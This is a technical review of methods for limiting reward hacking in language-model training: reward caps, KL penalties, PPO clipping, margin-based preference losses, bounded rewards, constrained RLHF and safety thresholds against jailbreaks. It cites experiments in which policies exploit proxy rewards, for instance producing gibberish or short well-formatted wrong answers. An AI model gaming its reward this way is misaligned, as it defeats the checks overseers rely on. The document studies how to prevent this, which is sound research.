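That calculation gives every honest response the same reward. Suppose instead that 30% of honest responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, which has the same average. The optimal policy then concentrates on the honest successes, which score slightly more than the hack and were 300 times as common to begin with, so it hacks only 0.2% of the time. This requires the policy to predict which honest attempts will succeed. If it can't, each honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3, and the hacking rate returns to 40%.

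Hacking is more common on hard problems, even for a policy that can tell problems apart. If the reference policy solves a problem honestly only one time in 10,000, the resulting policy hacks about 81% of the time and solves it honestly 13% of the time. A cap makes the best responses nearly equal in reward, so the choice between them depends on how often the reference policy produces each one. This favors the hack on problems where the reference policy hacks more often than it succeeds honestly.

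Lowering the ceiling would help in the version where all honest work earns 0.3. With a ceiling of 0.4 and $\beta=0.1$, the hack's share could not exceed about 0.27%. But training would then give the model almost no incentive to improve on honest work that earns 0.3.

A ceiling can also introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. If the clip also applies to losses, a trade that ruins the firm lowers the agent's reward no more than one that reaches the lower limit.

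## What PPO clipping and margin losses limit

Reward caps and KL penalties change which policy does best in training. PPO clipping does not change the best policy, but it limits the incentive to move a token's probability far in one round of updates. Margin losses set a target for the gap between the better and the worse response in a pair. Neither clipping nor a margin loss sets a threshold on the reward, though both resemble "good enough" rules because the pressure on a token or a pair can end at some point.

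### When the gradient vanishes

For each token, PPO maximizes the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A$, where $\rho$ is the token's probability ratio for the round and $A$ is its advantage. The table shows how fast this quantity changes as $\rho$ rises when $\epsilon=0.2$.

| Advantage | $\rho$ below 0.8 | $\rho$ from 0.8 to 1.2 | $\rho$ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
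| $A=2$ (better than expected) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $A=-2$ (worse than expected) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The gradient vanishes once a good token's probability has risen by more than 20%, or a bad token's has fallen by more than 20%. A token can also leave the range in the wrong direction, for example when an update meant for other tokens lowers a good token to 0.7 times its old probability. The full gradient then remains and pushes the token back, because PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped quantities. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, used the clipped quantity alone on simulated robot tasks, and training failed on all of them.

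### Clipping as a hinge loss

Let $s$ be $+1$ for a positive advantage and $-1$ for a negative one. Then

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big)=A+\epsilon|A|-|A|\,\max\big(0,\ \epsilon-s(\rho-1)\big)$$

To check this for a good token, suppose that $\rho\ge 1+\epsilon$. The last term is then zero, and both sides equal $(1+\epsilon)A$. If $\rho$ is smaller, the last term is $-A(1+\epsilon-\rho)$, and the right-hand side simplifies to $\rho A$. The same steps work for a bad token.

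Only the last term depends on the policy's parameters, so maximizing the clipped objective has the same gradient as minimizing a hinge loss with margin $\epsilon$ and weight $|A|$. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses this equivalence, which it credits to two papers from 2020, to study where clipped training converges. The equivalence turns each round of training into a classification problem, in which the sign of the advantage is the correct label and $\rho-1$ is the prediction. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with $A=2$ and $\rho=1.1$ has a remaining loss of 0.2. The loss reaches zero at $\rho=1.2$, and the token is then "satisfied" for that round.

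### Why this is not satisficing about reward

PPO's clipping margin applies to the change in a token's probability and does not set a level of reward that counts as enough. A token with an advantage of 100 and one with an advantage of 0.01 both stop contributing to the gradient when the ratio of new to old probability reaches 1.2. The size of the advantage affects only the size of the gradient before that point.

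In the next round, every ratio resets to 1. Advantages are relative to the policy's average outcome, so some tokens have positive advantages whenever outcomes differ. PPO therefore still pushes a policy that averages 95 points out of 100 toward its 98-point responses.

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting this process ends at a policy that maximizes the reward. In this setting, each action in each situation has its own adjustable probability, the advantages are exact, and every action is sampled infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction. If some action still had a positive advantage in the limit, repeated updates would drive the probability of all worse-than-average actions to zero. But advantages average to zero under the policy, so if an action keeps a substantial probability and a positive advantage, worse-than-average actions must also keep enough probability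 to balance it, which contradicts the previous step.

They also analyze small two-layer neural networks and find that the clip range changes the speed of convergence only by a constant factor. Within that theory, a narrower range affects how long training takes but not the policy it converges to. If the proxy reward is flawed, that is whatever policy best exploits the flaws. Language models are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions, and engineers stop training them long before convergence. Still, if such training stops short of the maximum proxy reward, something other than the clip range must be the reason.

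### Fifty rounds at a factor of 1.2

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.001% and turns out well in every round. If each round raises its probability by the full factor of 1.2, then after 50 rounds the total factor is

$$1.2^{50}\approx 9{,}100$$

and the token has a probability of about 9%. No single round has gone past the clip range. A whole response can move much faster, because the factors of its tokens multiply.

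The token's probability rises slowly at first, from 0.001% to 0.0012% in the first round, and is still below 0.1% after 25 rounds. Wang and colleagues consider this a drawback of ratio limits, because a policy that rarely tries the best action may take very long to adopt it. When the action is harmful, the delay is useful because it gives designers time to test the policy between rounds.

The KL divergences between successive policies understate the total drift, as they do when the reference policy is repeatedly reset. Engineers often combine clipping with a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy, which responds to the total drift. Of the two, only the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

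### Ratios that leave the range

A token's ratio can exceed the factor of 1.2 even within one round. Clipping removes the token's own contribution to the gradient once its ratio passes the margin, but all tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can keep moving the ratio. Momentum, which many training algorithms use to carry part of earlier updates into later ones, can also do this. Wang and colleagues prove that a ratio already outside the range moves farther out after a small enough step if the overall gradient points that way. In a million samples from their test tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. With a limit of 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks.

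*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) also reports ratios outside the clipping range, on a simulated four-legged robot. With $\epsilon=0.1$, clipping should keep ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, but the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. The range widened as the algorithm made more passes over the same batch.

Clipping doesn't limit the first step of a round, however large it is, because every ratio starts at 1, inside the range. In the idealized algorithm that Huang, Hsieh and colleagues use in their convergence proof, one round raises the probability of any sampled action with a positive advantage to at least $e\eta/(1+e\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=0.005$, such an action would go from a probability of one in a million to at least about 1.3% in one round.

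Clipping also applies only to tokens in the batch. For example, three possible next tokens might have probabilities of 50%, 49.9999% and 0.0001%, with only the first in the batch. An update could leave the first token at 50% and move all of the second token's probability to the third. The first token's ratio would be exactly 1, while the third token would be about 500,000 times as likely as before. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one would be 6.6 nats. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence in the opposite direction, from old policy to new, can be infinite even when the sampled token's ratio stays in range. Training has no particular reason to make the shift in this example, but clipping would not prevent it.

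One of Wang and colleagues' fixes reverses the slope outside the clipping range, so moving a ratio farther out lowers the objective. If the reversed slope is steep enough, the best policy for that round keeps every ratio within the limit. Their preferred method instead adds a KL penalty once the policy has moved a set distance. Sun and colleagues drop clipping and stop reusing a batch when the average of $|\rho-1|$ passes a threshold. These methods control a single round better than clipping does, but they all measure change from the previous policy, so the factors still multiply across rounds. The quantilizer's guarantee requires a single limit on how much more likely any complete response can become than it was under a fixed reference policy.

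### Does clipping imply a KL limit?

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that clipping keeps a policy close to its reference. The paper proposes scoring each step of an AI agent by how much likelier the step is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. It derives this score for training with a KL penalty, then adds a result meant to cover popular algorithms such as DAPO, which have dropped the penalty and rely on clipping.

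Let $R$ be the ratio of an action's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. If $R$ lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ for every action in every situation, and $\epsilon$ is small, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \approx\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(R-1)^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}$$

The approximation comes from expanding the logarithm around $R=1$. The first-order term disappears because $R$ averages 1 under the reference policy. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the limit is 0.02 nats.

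The algebra is correct, but PPO does not satisfy its premise. The clipped ratio compares the current policy with the policy that generated the latest batch, which is the reference policy only in the first round. Even in that round, clipping does not guarantee that the ratio stays in range for sampled tokens, and it does not constrain the other tokens at all. If the premise held throughout training with a clip range of 0.2, a token's probability could never rise from 10% under the reference policy to more than 12%, and the model could learn very little. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) reports that clip ranges as small as 0.0001 failed to stop a model trained without a KL penalty from drifting and overoptimizing.

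The limit would also apply to each token separately, so 0.02 nats per token can add up to 20 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. Designers therefore can't replace a KL penalty with a clip range and assume a similar limit. This doesn't undermine the scoring method that Oh and colleagues propose, because a probability ratio can help identify successful steps whether or not training kept it small.

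### Four preference losses past their target

Preference losses differ in how they measure the gap $g$ between the better and worse responses, and in how they behave when $g$ is large.

For DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, $g$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log density ratios. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses that difference without the factor $\beta$. *SLiC-HF* uses the difference in plain log-probabilities. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses the difference in average log-probability per token, multiplied by a scale factor. The losses are

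$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{DPO}}&=-\log\sigma(g) & L_{\text{SLiC}}&=\max(0,\,\delta-g)\\
L_{\text{IPO}}&=(g-m)^2 & L_{\text{SimPO}}&=-\log\sigma(g-\gamma)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\delta$, $m$ and $\gamma$ are margins. The table sets all three margins to 1. It shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the gap, which is the rate at which the loss falls as $g$ grows. A negative number means that training narrows the gap.

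| Loss | Push at $g=0$ | Push at $g=1$ | Push at $g=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| SLiC-HF | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | 2 | 0 | −8 |
| SimPO | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.018 |

At a gap of 5, DPO's push to widen the gap is about 75 times weaker than at the start, but it never reaches zero. That does no harm when people compare the same two responses many times and 70% prefer one, because the opposing votes put the minimum loss at a gap of about 0.85. But if the data contain only one vote on a pair, there is no opposing vote, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. The weight $\beta$ doesn't set a stopping point either. With $\beta=0.1$, $g$ reaches 5 only when the log density ratios differ by 50.

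*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) links this to the lack of a separate reward model, which helps restrain the policy in ordinary RLHF. Without one, a DPO policy can come to always give the same response. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adds that DPO's implied reward has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the KL term, whereas IPO uses preference probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

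That difference gives IPO a guarantee, at least on paper. The objective behind its loss is the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, with $m=1/(2\tau)$. This is KL-penalized training with a reward between 0 and 1, so the density-ratio bound for capped rewards applies. If the comparison policy is the reference policy itself, the average reward there is 0.5, and the bound becomes

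$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ \le\ e^{0.5/\tau}=e^{m}$$

The ideal policy makes no response more than 2.7 times as likely as it was before training if the margin is 1, or 148 times if the margin is 5. A policy trained on a finite set of pairs may exceed these limits.

IPO's limit on movement can also prevent useful corrections. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is a fixed distance from the reference policy's log-ratio. Suppose the reference policy makes the worse response 20 times as likely as the better one. At $m=1$, training is finished when the worse response is still about 7 times as likely. SLiC-HF's hinge loss limits the final gap rather than the change from the starting gap, so it would continue until the better response was 2.7 times as likely as the worse one, however far the policy had to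 move.

SimPO's margin increases the pressure to widen the gap, as the margin in the Llama 2 reward-model loss does. At a gap of 5, SimPO pushes 2.7 times as hard as DPO, and a larger $\gamma$ makes it push harder. SimPO also has no reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün show that, apart from the margin and an adjustment for length, it corresponds to maximizing reward plus entropy. For responses up to some fixed length, rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which is a poor substitute for a trusted distribution because it makes gibberish as likely as good prose. In their account, the fixed margin partly replaces the reference policy, which in DPO adjusts the required gap for each pair. This may help keep training stable, but it doesn't prevent rare responses from becoming common.

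### Responses outside the data

All four losses depend only on the gap between two responses in the data, so they barely constrain the probability of anything else. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses of equal length a probability of 1% each. Training could raise the better one to 1.46% and lower the worse one to 0.54%, or it could lower them to 0.01% and 0.0037%. The ratio is 2.7 in both cases, so DPO's and SimPO's losses are the same in both. SLiC-HF's hinge loss and IPO's loss, with margins of 1, are zero in both.

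In the second case, almost 2% of the policy's probability has moved to responses outside the pair. If all of it went to a harmful response that used to occur one time in a million, that response would become about 20,000 times as likely without affecting the loss. Training on pairs always somewhat changes the probabilities of other responses, because the same parameters produce all of them, but the loss doesn't determine which ones become more likely.

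A KL penalty in reinforcement learning applies to responses sampled from the current policy, so a response that becomes common soon appears in a batch and is penalized, whereas it may never appear in a fixed set of pairs. SLiC-HF's full loss has an extra term that rewards keeping certain target responses likely. This term reduces how much probability can move elsewhere but does not control where it goes.

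*SLiC-HF* describes a mild case of this. When the model was trained directly on human comparisons of summaries written by other models, the loss fell as expected, but the model's own summaries kept getting longer. Their length stabilized when the training pairs were sampled from the starting model instead. The paper attributes this to the other models' summaries being too unlike the model's own. A low loss on those summaries was therefore weak evidence about what the model would write.

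### Flooding

The plainest "good enough" loss comes from ordinary supervised learning. Ishida and colleagues proposed it in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) to reduce overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They call it flooding. It replaces the average training loss $L$ with

$$\tilde L=|L-b|+b$$

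where $b$ is a chosen flood level. Above $b$, training proceeds as usual. Below $b$, the gradient changes sign and training raises the loss again. With $b=0.1$, a loss of 0.05 counts as 0.15, so the model does better by returning to 0.1.

Flooding sets an explicit target for the average loss, but many different models can meet it. Suppose engineers flood DPO at 0.3 with two pairs in a batch. Both pairs could have a loss of 0.3, which means a gap of about 1 each. Or one could have a gap of 0.2 and a loss of 0.6, while the other has a very large gap and a loss near zero. Flooding treats these batches the same because both average 0.3, and any cap applied after averaging has this weakness. Flooding each pair separately at 0.31 would hold every gap near 1, much as IPO does, but it would still leave responses outside the data unconstrained.

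## Experiments with capped and saturating rewards

In theory, a ceiling on the reward removes the gain from extreme scores but doesn't prevent hacks that score just below it. How much a ceiling helps in practice therefore depends on whether flaws in reward models tend to produce extreme scores or scores below the ceiling.

### One model, many reward signals

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of compared responses. They first trained it to imitate the better response in each pair, and they trained a separate reward model that picked the better response in about 70% of test pairs. Then they ran PPO with a very small KL penalty ($\beta=0.005$). Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained policy's responses with the starting model's, and they used these comparisons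 as the true reward.

Without reward shaping, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. One trained model, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, replied with a string of technical words that meant almost nothing. Capping the reward at 5 reduced the damage, as did a larger KL penalty.

The table gives results after one epoch (one pass through the prompts). The win rates, corrected for response length, come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of instructions. The starting model would score 50%. $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward.

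| Reward used in training | Win rate | Response length (starting model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Standardized, $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Clipped to $\mu\pm s$ | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The centered sigmoid is Fu and colleagues' own gradual cap, centered on the score of a reference response. They also tried three changes to the reward model itself. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave 60.7%, and the other two changes gave 0%.

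These figures overstate the benefit of shaping because they compare the methods after the unshaped run had already failed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Stopping the unshaped run at its peak would have led to a much smaller loss than the gap in the table. The main benefit is a longer period in which engineers can safely stop training. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the win rates of min-max and of the averaged reward model declined, while the sigmoid's stayed fairly high. The sigmoid's reward curve also flattens during the good period, so engineers can see when to stop without running an outside evaluation. That is useful, but a higher true reward at the same proxy reward would be a stronger result.

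### Why one kind of clipping failed

A fixed ceiling helped while clipping to $\mu\pm s$ failed completely, perhaps because the clipping band depends on the policy's own recent scores. This explanation is inferred from the formulas, and the study did not test it. Suppose the mean starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 1. As training raises the average toward 1, the running mean follows and the ceiling moves to about 2. Responses above the current mean always earn more than average ones, so training keeps pushing the policy to score higher. A ceiling of 5 doesn't move, and the sigmoid also has a fixed anchor because its reference responses come from the frozen starting model.

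A moving ceiling can't be the whole explanation, since min-max scaling moves too. It subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range of scores seen. Dividing the reward by some number has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL penalty by that number. If scores have ranged over 20 points, min-max turns a $\beta$ of 0.005 into an effective 0.1, the larger penalty that helped when Fu and colleagues tried it on the raw reward. Clipping to $\mu\pm s$ leaves the reward's slope unchanged inside the band, so the KL penalty stays weak. Min-max may therefore have worked mainly as a stronger KL penalty. Freezing the clipping band at its initial position, and separately retuning $\beta$ for each method, would show how much the moving ceiling and the KL penalty each matter.

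### Where the ceiling sits

The density-ratio bound for capped rewards cannot explain the sigmoid's success. With an average starting reward of about 0.5 and $\beta=0.005$, the bound is $e^{100}$, about $3\times10^{43}$, so the optimal policy could make almost any response common. If the sigmoid protected the policy, it did so by changing what the policy optimized during training, without any worst-case guarantee.

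Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's estimated probability that a response beats the reference with how often DeepSeek-V3 actually preferred the response. The two rose together up to an estimate of about 0.8, and above that the relation weakened. An estimate of 0.8 corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid's slope at that point is 0.16, compared with 0.25 when the scores are equal, so raising the score further still increases the reward appreciably. At 4 points above the reference, the slope is below 0.02.

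Another of their functions, a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, shows that a bounded reward can still fail:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3(z-3)}}$$

where $z$ is the score relative to the reference. This reward also lies between 0 and 1, but about 90% of its rise comes between $z=2$ and $z=4$, where the reward model's estimates run from 0.88 to 0.98. The policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. A ceiling seems to help when the reward flattens out near the point where the score stops being reliable, and this function does most of its rewarding beyond that point.

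Sigmoids applied to raw scores did worse than sigmoids applied to centered scores, since a raw score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. Centering with one reference response per prompt worked about as well as with ten.

### Is the critic the real beneficiary?

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a partial response will eventually earn, and calculates each token's advantage by comparing the actual outcome with this prediction. Large, variable rewards are hard to predict, and an inaccurate critic produces inaccurate advantages, which can badly damage the policy even if the reward is accurate. Fu and colleagues think bounded rewards help largely by preventing this, and the critic's loss was much steadier with the sigmoid. They also prove that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is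 the discount factor, but this limit is a million for the $\gamma$ of 0.999 they used, so the theorem explains little.

Their further experiments used HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences over chat responses, with a different language model as judge. With A2C, another algorithm that uses a critic, Gemma2-2B trained on the unshaped reward failed in two separate ways. First, its proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell, which is reward hacking. Then the proxy reward dropped to about 1.7, and the win rate ended at 40%, compared with about 74% for the sigmoid reward. This second stage looks like a breakdown of training, because a policy that was successfully exploiting the reward model would have kept its high score. A failing critic could easily cause such a breakdown.

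The critic explanation is less convincing for the first stage, or for the UltraFeedback result, where the proxy reward kept rising as the responses got worse. The shifted sigmoid result is also hard to explain by the critic alone, since its rewards were just as bounded and the policy still hacked them.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) allows a partial test of the critic hypothesis because it has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid made less difference under GRPO, which they take as support for the hypothesis. With Llama3.1-8B, though, the unshaped win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as the proxy reward rose, while the sigmoid run ended near 62%, a difference that a critic cannot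 explain. With Qwen3-4B, neither run collapsed, and the unshaped one finished slightly ahead, at 84% to 81%.

GRPO's normalization could also explain the smaller effect, because it restores most of the incentive to improve that saturation removes. Suppose five responses score 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 points above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes their rewards into a range from 0.982 to 0.998, but dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches the gaps out again. The best response gets an advantage of 1.07, compared with 1.41 without the sigmoid.

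*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generators. When the scores within a group are close together, GRPO turns tiny differences into large advantages, and the policy is optimized for features unrelated to quality. With one reward model, the score kept rising while the images became oversaturated and began to collapse at around step 160. Rewards based on pairwise comparisons kept more variation within each group and reduced the hacking. The smaller benefit of bounded rewards under GRPO is therefore weak evidence about the critic. Because GRPO rescales the reward before combining it with the KL penalty, a reward ceiling and a KL weight $\beta$ also no longer determine a density-ratio bound.

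### Larger models and later comparisons

On HH-RLHF, Fu and colleagues also tried PPO with larger models. With the unshaped reward, Gemma2-9B hacked the reward and then collapsed to a win rate of zero, while the sigmoid run stayed stable. Llama3.1-8B collapsed similarly without shaping, but the sigmoid kept its win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B again did not collapse, even without the sigmoid. To check the judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses from the sigmoid runs. One preferred the trained policy 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

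Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), an independent group, later used the centered sigmoid as a baseline in *GEOALIGN*, training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on dialogue and mathematics. Their method looks for high-scoring responses that would push the model in a very different direction from the rest of the batch, and replaces them with other responses to the same prompt. They report that it outperformed the sigmoid. This shows that limiting the size of the reward misses some unreliable responses, but it doesn't replicate the original comparison between shaped and unshaped rewards. These models are all far smaller than the strongest current ones, and more capable policies may be better at finding hacks that score just below a ceiling.

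### Log-sigmoid rewards

The log-sigmoid method in the table comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They define a response as good if people would prefer it to a reference response, and train on the logarithm of that probability:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

This reward has a ceiling of 0 but no floor. It rises almost one for one with the raw score well below the reference, and levels off above it. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training on the raw score multiplies the better one's probability relative to the other's by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01.

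The reference score acts as the threshold. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they drew 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO at several KL weights, using either log-sigmoid or raw rewards. The log-sigmoid versions had higher win rates at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a separate language model. Their responses also showed fewer known tricks, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

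The experiments compare runs at equal KL divergence, so a slower run doesn't look better just because its policy changed less. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the reward model used in training, so it may share some of that model's flaws. The second judge reduces this concern.

Neither part of the method worked alone. Centering without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and a log-sigmoid with the same reference score for every prompt did worse than the raw reward. Like the centered sigmoid, the method depends on a sensible threshold for each prompt.

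Fu and colleagues got a much worse result from the log-sigmoid, slightly below their starting model. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues tried many KL weights, while Fu and colleagues compared the methods at a single, very low one. The threshold could matter too. The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid have almost the same slope far above the reference, but setting the reference at the 85th percentile moves the flat part to higher scores, where the reward model may be less reliable. The log-sigmoid can also give very bad responses large negative rewards, which might destabilize the critic. Neither study tests these explanations separately. In both versions, training still maximizes the chance of beating the reference, but the gain shrinks as that chance approaches certainty.

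### Bounded rewards that add up to a hack

Bounding each reward does not stop a policy from collecting the easy ones and neglecting the hard one. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with the sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format and acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which score 2 out of 3, while a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long scores 1.

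The intended behavior, a short, correct and well-formatted answer, would still have earned the highest reward, 3. But the policy learned to earn the easier points first, and then produced too few correct answers to learn from. After training, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%. The same recipe raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

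Yuan and colleagues' remedy moves weight from rewards that are already high and stable to those that lag behind. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 60.7%, but the model followed the format less often. The method resembles satisficing because a reward loses influence once the policy does well on it.

Wang and colleagues combine several rewards by adding their log-sigmoids. If the judgments are independent, this sum is the log-probability that a response is good in every respect. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two measures, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw scores ranks them equally. Adding the log-sigmoids favors the first response, because it has an 81% chance of being good on both measures, compared with about 45% for the second. The log-sigmoid has no floor, so a very poor result on one measure can outweigh any success on the others.

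### Training to a target

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) come closer to satisficing in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They measure the level at which each reward stops being useful, then train the policy to reach that level and stay there.

They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for the true reward. They trained the model on each reward separately, without a KL penalty, and recorded the reward score at which this average peaked, which they call the proxy point. They also fitted a surface to the results to find the best pair of targets, because the two rewards were correlated.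 Using this pair gave better results than using the two separate peaks.

Their most successful method minimizes the KL divergence from the starting model while requiring each average reward to equal its target. Each reward has a weight that adjusts during training. The weight is positive while the average is too low and becomes negative when it is too high, so training pushes the reward back down. This method scored higher than ordinary PPO and held up better when they trained three times as long. A version that only required rewards to reach their targets did nearly as well, but the intent score drifted past its peak. Maximizing the rewards with the targets as upper limits worked less well, probably because training became unstable.

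The targets had to be accurate, since setting them 10% too high or too low made the results worse. Finding them took about ten training runs, though a search method that adjusted the targets within one longer run also worked well. Both methods require designers to have some access to the true reward. If human ratings supply it, the ratings have to be good enough for designers to detect its peak.

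The constraint applies to the average reward, so it has the weakness of any cap applied after averaging. The policy closest to the reference policy in KL divergence, among all those with a given average reward, is also the optimum under a KL penalty with some weight $\beta$. At the optimum, the method therefore selects a good stopping point among the policies that a KL penalty could already produce. It doesn't cap the density ratio of a rare disastrous response with an extreme score. It does change the aim of training, because once the rewards reach their targets, only closeness to the starting model is left to maximize.

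*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single reward model based on a language model, using a gold reward model to locate the proxy point. This setup is closer to ordinary RLHF than the earlier experiment with GPT-2 and two hand-picked measures, but it still requires a more accurate reward model than the one being optimized.

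### Thresholds for safety

Two methods cite Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing directly. Both act while a model writes its response and leave its parameters unchanged.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which maximizes one reward while requiring others to reach a threshold. In the main example, it maximizes helpfulness, with a KL penalty, and requires an average harmlessness score of at least −12 on a scale from −36 to 0. The threshold came from a test in which GPT-4 judged more than 90% of responses scoring above −12 to be harmless. SITAlign beat a method that maximizes a weighted sum of both rewards by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, but the weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness. Raising the threshold further eventually stopped improving harmlessness but continued to reduce helpfulness.

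SITAlign satisfices only the secondary goal. It does not limit the helpfulness score, so it still favors responses that exploit flaws in that score. The harmlessness constraint applies to an average, so very safe continuations can offset unsafe ones. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, apply a safety threshold to individual reasoning steps. Their method, SafeThink, scores each step for safety on a scale from −1 to 1. If a step scores below 0, SafeThink rejects it, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and lets the model continue. They chose 0 because GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses scoring above it to be safe. They tested several phrases and chose one that made safe steps likely while changing the model's behavior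 little. SafeThink thus minimizes KL divergence from the original model subject to the threshold, rather than maximizing safety.

In tests on models that reason about images, SafeThink reduced the success of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One model's rate of unsafe responses fell from 69.1% to 5.7%, and another's from 63.3% to 5.7%. Accuracy on a visual mathematics benchmark fell only from 65.2% to 65.0%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

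Ghosal and colleagues also tried drawing up to 20 candidate steps from the original model and keeping the safest. Under attack, even the best candidate stayed below the threshold, because the model almost never produced a safe step. A quantilizer built on that model would have the same problem, since it can only select actions that are likely under its trusted distribution. SafeThink avoids this problem by changing the context from which the model draws its next step. But no policy was trained against the safety score in these tests, so they show that a threshold can be enough for safe behavior, but not that it would still work against a policy learning to exploit it.

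## Experiments with KL penalties, early stopping, clipping and margins

KL penalties, early stopping and clipping leave the proxy reward unchanged but limit how far training moves the policy. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether this helps, partly because they compared policies at different points in training.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters to follow instructions. They optimized them against small proxy reward models, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the score from the larger "gold" model. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves describe how the gold score changed:

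$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ measures how soon overoptimization sets in. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls back to zero, the starting model's score, at four times its peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times its peak's KL divergence.

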